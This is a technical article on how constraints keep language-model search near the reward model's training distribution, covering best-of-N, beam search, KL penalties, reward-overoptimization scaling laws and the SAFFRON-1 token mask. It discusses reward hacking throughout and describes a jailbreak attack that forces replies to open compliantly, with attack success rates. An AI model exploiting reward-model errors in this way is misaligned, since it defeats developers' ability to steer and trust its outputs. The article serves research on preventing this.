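# Conservative exploration constraints: keeping language model search within the training distribution

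## Search, reward models and the training distribution

A conservative exploration constraint keeps an automated search over a language model's possible responses close to the text for which the scores guiding the search are reliable. Developers can improve a language model's output by generating many responses and favouring those that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and its scores are unreliable for text very different from them, so the search can return bad text with an excellent score. Some constraints block individual tokens or penalize distance from the original model, while others limit how strongly the search favours high scores or lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "conservative exploration constraint" for one such rule, which is part of a search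 for safe answers, but the phrase also describes the others.

### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the response and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after a question about the French capital, and then gives the token that ends the response a probability of 0.5, the one-word answer has a probability of 0.4.

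A model and a prompt define a probability distribution over all possible responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 different ten-token responses, nearly all of them gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability. The support of a distribution is the set of responses with nonzero probability. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so the support strictly includes every possible response. In practice, "support" means the responses with more than negligible probability. The threshold for "negligible" is a choice, and several of the constraints amount to setting that threshold.

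The base model is the language model that a search samples from, or that further training starts from. Papers also call it the reference policy, because in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is usually a model that developers have already tuned to follow instructions, rather than one trained only on web text, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

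### Where the scores come from

To build a reward model, developers show people (or another AI system) two responses to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. They then take a language model, attach an output layer that yields a single number, and train it on the recorded choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects numbers to choices. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

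1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that the judge picks the first response, and scores of 5 and 1 imply 98%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the first response and 1.31 if the judge picked the second. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

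The proxy reward is the score that the reward model outputs. The true reward is the quality that developers want this score to track, such as the correctness of a proof or the usefulness of advice.

An ordinary reward model scores a finished response, while a process reward model scores partial text. Some kinds of search need these partial scores to drop a bad line of reasoning early. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a marker follows each step of a solution and the score at that marker depends only on the prompt and the steps so far.

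Papers define such a score differently. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it is the probability that the latest step is correct, and the training data mark where the first error occurs. Other work treats it as the probability that the partial solution will end in a correct answer. The two probabilities can differ, because a partial solution may contain only valid steps and still be unlikely to reach the answer. *FunPRM* (2026) describes an easy way to get labels for the second, which is to sample a number of completions from the base model and take the fraction that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 do, the label is 0.75. The label depends partly on the base model, because a stronger model would reach the right answer from more of the same partial solutions.

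### Three kinds of search

Search here means any procedure that generates alternatives and favours those with high proxy reward. The simplest is best-of-N, which draws N independent responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The base model does not change, and N determines how unusual the returned response is likely to be. With N = 16, a response that has a one in a million probability under the base model will be drawn in about one in 60,000 runs.

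Beam search extends each of a handful of unfinished responses with several candidate tokens or steps, scores the extended versions with a process reward model, keeps the best few and repeats. Monte Carlo tree search also grows a tree of partial responses, but it looks ahead along branches before choosing which to expand. Both methods select repeatedly, and the selection compounds. A search that keeps the best of four continuations at each of 30 steps scores only 120 continuations, but in effect it picks one path out of about 10^18.

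The extra selection takes a lot of computation and is not always worthwhile. Qiu and colleagues tested the methods on a tenth of a benchmark of harmful requests, using an attack that forces a response to begin with compliant words. Letting beam search explore four continuations per node instead of two reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 56%, but increased the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Best-of-N reduced the rate to about 50% with roughly 90 trillion operations.

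Reinforcement learning searches over policies and produces a new model, whereas the other methods return a response. A training program samples responses, scores them, adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, and then samples again from the adjusted model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general scheme of learning from a user's feedback what to achieve and using reinforcement learning to find out how. Because each round starts from the model the previous round produced, responses that the base model would almost never have produced can gradually become typical. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this training, restricts the size of each step, but many small steps still add up. Lambert reports that such training moves a model much further from its starting point than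 best-of-N does.

### What "training distribution" can mean

The advice to stay within the training distribution is ambiguous, because three different bodies of text are in play.

A reward model learns to score text from the responses that judges compared, which are a tiny fraction of all possible text. Chaudhari and colleagues measure this coverage with two ratios, both extremely small: the share of all possible prompts that the data contain and, for those prompts, the share of all possible responses. Many different scoring functions fit the labelled examples perfectly but disagree elsewhere, and the data can't be used to determine which is right. A response is out-of-distribution for the reward model when it is unlike its training examples.

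Best-of-N sampling draws from another distribution, the base model's own outputs. Both distributions derive from human text, the books and web pages that developers first trained the language model on.

Most constraints measure distance from the base model's outputs because the base model can compute a probability for any response in one pass through the network. Measuring distance from the reward model's training data would require building another model to estimate it, since the data are a finite list that contains almost none of the responses a search will generate. Someone who downloads a finished reward model may not have that data at all.

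The base model is a reasonable stand-in for the reward model's training data when that data came from judges comparing responses the base model wrote for prompts like those it will later face, because text typical of the base model is then typical of the data too. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) build their theory on this case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They define the reward model's error as the squared gap between proxy and true reward, averaged over the base model's samples, and note that fitting a reward model to such samples is standard practice. But this average can hide rare, large errors. If the reward model is wrong by one point on one response in 10,000 and right on the rest, its mean squared error is only 0.0001, yet a hard enough search will find that response.

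In other set-ups, the reward data is less closely related to the base model. Qiu and colleagues search over the outputs of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. They trained their reward model on safety scores for dialogues that Anthropic published in 2022, so Llama 3 cannot have written any of the responses.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, provides some evidence on how much a mismatch matters. It reports PPO runs with 17 reward models on one base model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. With well-matched reward models of at least decent quality, the trained model did about as well as a related model that scores 60.3. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained from a different language model, and also when its training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Every run penalized distance from the base model,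 but the penalty did not make up for the mismatch. The reward model's starting model mattered more than its training prompts. Since that is not strictly a difference in data, the experiment supports only part of the argument about distributions. In best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models, by contrast, a reward model's benchmark score predicted the quality of the chosen responses well (a correlation of 0.87), possibly because a mild search stays where the reward model's scores are still informative. The experiment did not test that explanation.

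Human text also differs from the base model's outputs. Low probability under the base model is a reasonable sign of garbled language, because the model's early training fitted it to human writing. But later tuning narrows what the model produces. For example, blunt one-line replies are common among people but may be rare from a model tuned to be a polite assistant, and a constraint built on that model will then treat them as far from the model's distribution.

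### Measuring the distance

The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new model P and a base model Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after training the new model gives each 0.5. Then KL(new‖base) is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which comes to −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. Two identical models would give zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the geometric sense, and the direction matters more as B becomes rarer under the base model:

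| Base model's probability for B | KL(new‖base), in nats | KL(base‖new), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

KL(new‖base) grows without limit when the new model puts substantial probability on text that the base model would almost never produce, which is the behaviour a conservative constraint is meant to discourage. KL(base‖new) mostly penalizes the new model for no longer producing text that was common before. Pretraining uses this second direction, with human text in place of the base model, so the language model incurs a loss whenever it gives low probability to something people wrote.

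Summing over 10^45 responses is infeasible, so programs estimate the divergence from samples. They draw responses from the new model, take each response's log-probability under the new model minus its log-probability under the base model, and average the differences. Lambert describes a penalty on this divergence as the most popular way, as of 2026, to constrain reinforcement learning from human feedback.

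### Conservatism in offline reinforcement learning

Lowering reward estimates for actions the data do not cover is an idea from offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed record of past decisions, such as driving logs or hospital charts, without trying anything new. The learning program estimates the reward of each action, but for actions missing from the record it has to extrapolate. Some of these estimates are far too high, and a program that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick those. An agent that could try the actions would soon discover the mistake, but one limited to a fixed record cannot. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training objective to push estimates down for actions the learned policy favours and up for actions in the record, so the policy's estimated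 value tends to err on the low side. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a more general method, which subtracts from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. They proved that the resulting policy does well if the record covers what a good policy would do, even if it covers little else. Treating uncertain rewards as if they were low is called pessimism, and Huang and colleagues apply it to language models. The two settings are closely parallel because a search can generate any number of new responses, but the human judgements behind the reward model stay fixed.

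Before either paper, Leike and colleagues had argued that caution alone would not be enough, because a reward model has to be accurate on situations the agent has never visited, both to steer it away from bad ones and to draw it towards good ones. Their example of a good one was Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. The move turned the game, but no human would have recommended it, and a rule that penalizes unfamiliar moves would have penalized it.

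## How search finds the reward model's errors

A reward model can score almost every response correctly and still be a poor guide, because a search returns the response with the highest score and not a typical one. For any response,

proxy reward = true reward + error.

A response can score highest in a large sample because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both are true. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of true reward and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 samples then has an average proxy reward of about 3.5, half of which is error. The errors average about zero across all 100 samples, but picking the maximum favours responses with large positive errors.

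Errors like these make search less efficient but don't make its results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that when true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, expected true reward rises linearly with proxy reward. The slope is the variance of true reward divided by the variance of proxy reward, which is one half in the example. A harder search still finds better responses, but they improve less than their scores do. True reward can fall only if the errors depart from this pattern, for instance by having heavier tails than a normal distribution or by being largest on bad responses.

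A single rare error of that kind can make best-of-N return a bad response, even if the reward model ranks almost all pairs correctly. Suppose the reward model gives the correct score to 999 of every 1,000 responses from the base model, but gives the remaining one, which is bad, the highest score. Only 1 in 500 random pairs of responses would include the bad one, so the reward model would rank at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. The table assumes that the true reward of the ordinary responses follows the normal distribution above and that the bad response has a true reward of −5.

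| N | Chance of returning the bad response | Average true reward of the returned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 512 | 40% | −0.2 |
| 4,096 | 98% | −4.9 |

The best ordinary response improves slowly with N, from an average of 2.2 at N = 50 to 3.6 at N = 4,096. The chance of drawing the bad response grows almost in proportion to N until that chance is large. True reward therefore peaks near N = 50 and then falls sharply, while proxy reward rises throughout.

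### Unfamiliar text and rare text

In this example the reward model fails on something the base model writes once in a thousand attempts. A reward model can also fail on text unlike anything in its training data, such as one flattering phrase repeated for a page. Best-of-N will almost never sample such a page, but beam search and reinforcement learning can move towards it gradually.

A support constraint excludes responses that are practically impossible under the base model or the training data, such as a repeated phrase. It still allows a one-in-a-thousand response, which may be fluent, confident and wrong while using only ordinary tokens. A threshold strict enough to exclude that response would also exclude equally rare good responses, which the search is meant to find.

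Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. The model learns to reward length, and search then selects longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. Very long answers are rare under the base model and poorly represented in the reward model's training data, so whether a support constraint excludes them depends on its threshold.

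In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy a small reward model loses on unfamiliar text. The model had learned from English summaries, and its task was to predict which of two summaries people had preferred. The researchers used software to translate the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy.

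| Source texts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses lowered the reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, which matters because a search changes only the responses. Translating the summaries removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may come from the translation software, which can blur the differences between two summaries.

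LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words to vary how strange the text was. With a few changes, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, leaving it overconfident. With many changes, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on normal text. A confidence check would therefore catch gibberish but miss slightly odd text, which a search starting from ordinary responses is likely to reach first.

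The reward model in that test is far smaller than current ones, so its percentages are a poor guide to those of current models. Most of the more recent evidence is about what happens after the search. For example, the PPO runs in RewardBench 2 measured the quality of the trained model, not the accuracy of the reward model. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that the process reward model accompanying Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct showed limited generalization outside the training distribution.

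### The scaling laws of reward hacking

Measuring how true reward rises and then falls requires judging many responses, and human judges are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward, which they call the gold reward. They sampled pairs of responses from the base model and used the large reward model to label the better response in each pair. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons, searched against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the large reward model. Most experiments used a base model with 1.2 billion parameters.

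Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the new distribution from the base model. For best-of-N the divergence follows from N alone, as ln N − (N − 1)/N. It comes to 1.4 nats at N = 10, 5.2 at N = 512 and 7.3 at N = 4,096. With the base model's average reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the measurements:

- best-of-N: true reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·ln d)

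The constants a and b depend on the search method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, true reward would peak at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or about N = 1,400. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and bends more gently, because ln d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and tested it at N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still predicted well.

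They attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy reward mainly to the harmless noise described above, and b mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

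In the best-of-N experiment, the base model wrote both the training pairs and the candidates, so the search could only return text within the base model's support. True reward still fell, which shows that a support constraint does not protect against a hard enough search.

KL distances are not comparable between methods. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues found the same inefficiency on summarization and safety tasks in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They used samples from the base model to calculate the highest average score any method could reach at each distance. Best-of-N came close to that limit, while PPO and the related method GRPO reached only a fraction of it. A cap of 10 nats therefore permits a very extensive best-of-N search but might stop reinforcement learning early.

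Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show why a small error can have a large effect in training. When the training objective is the average proxy reward minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, the best possible model multiplies each response's base probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Overrating a response by 2 points multiplies its weight before rescaling by about 7 when λ is 1, and by about 485 million when λ is 0.1.

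They dispute the claim that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, which both of Gao and colleagues' formulas roughly imply at short distances. They prove that the gain in the score that training optimizes is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. The two results agree when scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The divergence is then σ²/(2λ²) in each direction and the gain is σ²/λ, which equals σ times the square root of twice the divergence. For other distributions of scores, the square root formula is only an approximation or an upper limit.

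The reinforcement learning formula seems to describe other methods as well as PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods that train a language model on preference data without building a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements used in place of true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. So reward hacking can occur without an explicit reward model, and these methods still need a constraint.

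### How the safe distance depends on the data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy within K nats of the base model can then improve on it by at most

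σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits the gain from any shift in probability, since moving K nats raises the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The other term reflects what the developers know from M comparisons, which cover at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. They have no evidence about the remaining responses, so they can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The permitted distance should therefore grow like ln(pM), which means ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

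This limit levels off with distance, whereas the 2022 curves turn downwards. The difference comes from how the reward model scores responses missing from its training data. To show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparison data. A response missing from the data gets the average score, so searching harder against this proxy never lowers the expected true reward. A trained neural network, however, extrapolates and gives some such responses scores far above the average.

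In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the judge, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M.

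A straight line in ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, because ln M and √(ln M) have nearly the same shape over this range. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish between the formulas for the smallest. The evidence is therefore much stronger for slow, roughly logarithmic growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

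The experiment confirms with newer and larger models that the peak depends on the reward model's data. It does not test the reinforcement learning formula, because Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. Instead, they approximated the result of training by reweighting samples from the base model. As in the 2022 study, a reward model replaced human judges, so neither study measures human judges' own errors.

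### Selecting at every step

An error in best-of-N costs one selection. Beam search selects after every step, so an early error determines which text it explores afterwards.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this process for a search that keeps a single partial solution. The paper calls a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. The search fails at a step when a non-viable candidate scores higher than every viable one. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but also that a non-viable one receives a mistakenly high score. A weak base model makes both a lack of viable candidates and a mistakenly high score more likely, since it produces few viable candidates and many non-viable ones.

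The search can't recover from a failure at any step, so its chance of getting through all the steps is the product of its chances at each one. With a 5% risk of failure per step, the search has only a 36% chance of still having a viable partial solution after 20 steps. A beam that keeps four partial solutions is safer, because the search fails only if at least four non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones. But each step still carries some risk, so the search is more likely to fail on longer solutions.

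Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how much luck adds to the best wrong candidate. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that every score contains normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus equals the correct candidate's advantage when

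n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is about 8 candidates if the advantage is twice the noise, and about 91 if it is three times the noise. Reducing the noise a little therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues interpret this limit as the point beyond which search is expected to do worse than taking a single sample, but their assumptions do not quite support that. A random pick from n candidates is correct with probability 1/n, and under equal noise the top-scoring candidate is always correct more often than that. Beyond the limit, the correct step will often not score highest, but search still does better than a random pick. Search does worse than a single sample only if the scores favour wrong steps.

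Something similar happened in their experiment, which used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions from ten subjects. In one condition, each model's partial answers were scored by how predictable the text was under that model. Widening the beam from one to four lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and made no difference for Qwen. This scoring rule favours text that is highly probable under the base model, so straying into unusual text did not cause the losses. A plausible reason is that fluent but wrong steps are easy to predict.

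With a process reward model but the same language models and beam widths, accuracy rose instead, by 8.9 points for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. But a beam of width four compares only 16 candidates per step, and wider beams took too much compute to test. The experiment therefore can't establish whether, or where, search against this reward model would start to lower accuracy.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* finds that tree search guided by a process reward model did not beat best-of-N, despite using more compute. It attributes this to scores that estimate the value of partial solutions poorly and become less reliable as the reasoning gets longer. Joo and Klabjan instead assume that early scores are the noisiest, because the final answer is still far away. The risk compounds in both cases, but the best remedy may be to keep more options at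 the start if early scores are noisy, or to wait for complete answers if later scores are.

Joo and Klabjan's own measurements are mixed. They compared beam search with best-of-N using two base models, four mathematics benchmarks and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. Best-of-N was more accurate in 9 of the 16 combinations, beam search in 5, and the two tied in 2. Most differences were small. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 72.4% with beam search and 75.2% with best-of-N when the budget was 16 candidates. But Phi-3.5-mini did better with beam search on all four benchmarks when the budget was 64.

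Joo and Klabjan also tested a rule for choosing which partial solutions to keep that favors a high total score but penalizes similarity among the solutions chosen. The reasoning is that a reward model that overrates one partial solution will probably overrate others like it, so a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. With Phi-3.5-mini and 64 candidates, this rule raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 70.2%, compared with 65.8% for best-of-N. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the modified version lost 1.4%, although this test used only 100 problems.

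None of these results with process reward models shows the drop in true reward with more search that Gao and colleagues observed for finished responses. Errors in the step scores often made beam search a worse use of computation than best-of-N, but in Joo and Klabjan's data, raising the budget from 16 to 64 still improved the accuracy of ordinary beam search for both base models on every benchmark.

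## Blocking tokens the reward model never saw

Qiu and colleagues built SAFFRON-1 to stop Llama 3 8B from answering harmful requests. It is a beam search that selects after every token. The search considers only tokens that the base model is fairly likely to write next, and it never adds a token that is missing from the reward model's training data. Qiu and colleagues call the second rule the conservative exploration constraint.

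### Scoring every next token in one call

To compare 20 possible next tokens, a search has to run an ordinary process reward model 20 times, once with each token appended. With a beam of 32 partial responses, that makes 640 runs for every token added. Qiu and colleagues say this extra computation is why ordinary beam search did poorly against best-of-N in their first tests.

Their replacement, a multifurcation reward model, reads a partial response once and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the same beam needs only 32 runs. For a partial response s and a possible next token a, it calculates

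score(a | s) = w_a · f(s) + b_a.

Here f(s) is a list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far, s, and w_a is a list of weights for the token a. The last term, b_a, is the token's bias, a single number that is the same in every context. The result estimates the score that an ordinary process reward model would give to s followed by a.

The training scores came from Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. Qiu and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and recorded its score after every token, which gave them about 4 million scores. They then turned Llama Guard itself into the new reward model. They adjusted the network with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. They also trained the biases but kept the weights w_a fixed.

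Each position in a dialogue supplies a score for only the token that comes next. If the text continues with "help", training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted score for "help" and Llama Guard's score. The predictions for "assist", "not" and all other tokens do not affect that difference. Scoring the likely alternatives too would have required running Llama Guard once for each.

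The trained model reproduces most of Llama Guard's scores to within one point, on a scale from about −10 to +10. This comparison appears to cover only the tokens in the dialogues, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the scores are for the alternative tokens a search considers.

### Why an unseen token's score is unreliable

Some tokens never occur in the training dialogues. Qiu and colleagues give non-English tokens as an example. They state in Proposition 1 that training provides no information about the biases of these tokens.

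If a token C is never the next token in the training data, its bias keeps its initial value because the gradient of that bias is always zero. A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes, and the training program uses it to decide which way to move the parameter. At a position where the next token is "help", the loss depends on the score for "help", and therefore on the bias for "help", but not on any other token's bias. Since C is never the next token, the gradient of its bias is zero at every position, and so is the average over positions.

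However, Qiu and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that can also shrink parameters towards zero at every step, whatever their gradients. If this shrinkage was switched on and the bias did not start at zero, the bias could still move, but it would not reflect any data.

The constraint replaces the score of every unseen token with minus infinity. Suppose the beam holds one partial response, the base model's likely next tokens are A, B and C, with predicted scores of −4, 2 and 9, and C is unseen. The search would normally append C, but the constraint sets C's score to minus infinity, so the search appends B. This is the most extreme form of pessimism, because the constraint would block C even if 9 were the correct score.

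The proposition covers only the bias, which is one part of the score. C's weights also stay the same because Qiu and colleagues froze them, but f(s) changes throughout training, so C's score moves as a side effect of fitting the scores of other tokens. It may well move in a sensible direction, because the frozen weights come from a language model, in which tokens with similar uses tend to have similar weights. Training that lowers the score of an English insult will probably lower the score of its French equivalent too.

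In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens froze the same layer in a similar reward model, hoping this would help it generalize to unseen tokens. Qiu and colleagues warn that the scores of such tokens might be arbitrary, but they do not measure how wrong the scores are.

### Gaps that the mask leaves open

The mask allows a token in every context if it occurs even once in the training data. Troshin and colleagues describe a reward model's task as completing a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The training data fill in very few cells, because most long contexts occur only once and their rows have a single known score. The mask removes the columns that are completely empty, but almost all the cells in the other columns are also empty, and the search still relies on extrapolation for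 those. For example, the word "mix" has a well-trained bias, but that bias is the same in a cake recipe and in instructions for making a poison.

Extrapolation can work well when a token has much the same effect in every context. Troshin and colleagues found that the tables for toxicity and for positive sentiment had a simple structure, and that a one-call reward model controlled both about as well as one that scored each candidate separately. They also describe a case where a one-call model would fail. If a rule allows some combinations of first and last names and forbids others, no name is good or bad by itself, and with enough names the model cannot represent the rule, however much data it has. Harmful advice probably falls between these cases, since some words are warning signs in almost any context, while the significance of others depends entirely on the request.

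The list of unseen tokens may be incomplete. Qiu and colleagues trained on at most the first 128 tokens of each dialogue, so training never included tokens that appear only after that point. Qiu and colleagues do not specify whether the mask blocks these tokens.

They also do not report how many tokens the mask blocks, or how often the search would otherwise have chosen a blocked token. The search already excludes tokens the base model is unlikely to write. For English requests, these will usually include tokens from other languages, so the mask may have changed very few replies in their tests. The mask should matter more for requests in languages missing from the training dialogues, where it could also block ordinary, safe words.

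### Results against harmful requests

Qiu and colleagues tested the whole system on two sets of harmful requests, Harmful HEx-PHI and Ai2 Refusals, under an attack that forces the opening of the reply. All the search methods used about as much computation as best-of-32. The table gives the proportion of requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
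| No defence | 0.897 | 0.660 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.794 | 0.435 |
| Beam search | 0.758 | 0.415 |
| Best-of-N | 0.582 | 0.285 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.409 | 0.175 |

Ai2 Refusals has 200 requests, so SAFFRON-1 gave 35 harmful replies where best-of-N gave 57.

These results do not show that the mask helped, because no experiment compares the system with and without it. The more efficient reward model alone could explain much of the gain, since it lets the search examine far more candidates for the same computation. Qiu and colleagues also store the intermediate results for text that several partial responses share, to avoid recomputing them. This storage does not explain the whole gain, because SAFFRON-1 still did better than best-of-N when both used it.

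Widening the beam reduced harmful replies on Harmful HEx-PHI at every step:

| Beam width | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 0.827 | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.497 | 0.382 | 0.336 |

Reward hacking would eventually make this proportion level off or rise, and it shows no sign of doing either up to a width of 64. But the replies had at most 32 tokens, roughly two sentences. A longer reply gives the search more opportunities to find an error, and a reply that opens with a refusal can still turn harmful later. Every request in both sets was harmful, so the experiment also does not measure how the search affects answers to ordinary questions.

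Qiu and colleagues also compared the wording of SAFFRON-1's refusals with that of DeepAlign, a defence that retrains the language model. Of DeepAlign's replies, 76.97% began with "I cannot fulfill your request", and 80.91% included a stock sentence about being just an AI. Qiu and colleagues give no matching percentages for SAFFRON-1, but the six refusals they print are more varied, and some suggest where to find help. Some of the wording is odd, with the model introducing itself as "a professional ethics enthusiast" in one example and "a human rights advocate" in another. The reward model scores only safety, so the search doesn't discourage a safe but peculiar phrase as long as each token is likely enough.

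*Efficient Inference Scaling for Safety Assurance*, a later version of the paper on the NeurIPS website, still lists the constraint as one of the system's three main components. Its abstract does not mention testing the mask by itself.

Some indirect evidence comes from a similar reward model without a mask, described in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It also scores every next token in one call. Training pushes the score of a partial response to equal the highest score among all its possible next tokens, including tokens that never appear in the data. If an unseen token mistakenly gets a score of 9, training will pull the score of the text before it towards 9, and then the score of the text before that. Conservative Q-learning addresses this kind of error in offline reinforcement learning.

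Their method nevertheless raised the average reward on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, as measured by a separate reward model, from 0.98 to 2.05, the same as PPO. Errors on unseen tokens therefore do not always ruin a search. But the task was easier than resisting an attack, and the method added the base model's log-probability to each token's score, a safeguard that SAFFRON-1 lacks.

### Restricting the search to likely tokens

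SAFFRON-1 uses a rule called top-p to limit its search to the base model's likely tokens. The rule sorts tokens by probability and keeps them from the top until their total probability reaches p, which Qiu and colleagues set to 0.8. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, the rule keeps the first three. The number of tokens kept depends on how evenly the base model spreads probability among them. When one token has a probability of 0.9, only that token passes and the search cannot branch at that step. When 1,000 tokens are almost equally likely, about 800 pass. The related top-k rule keeps a fixed number of tokens.

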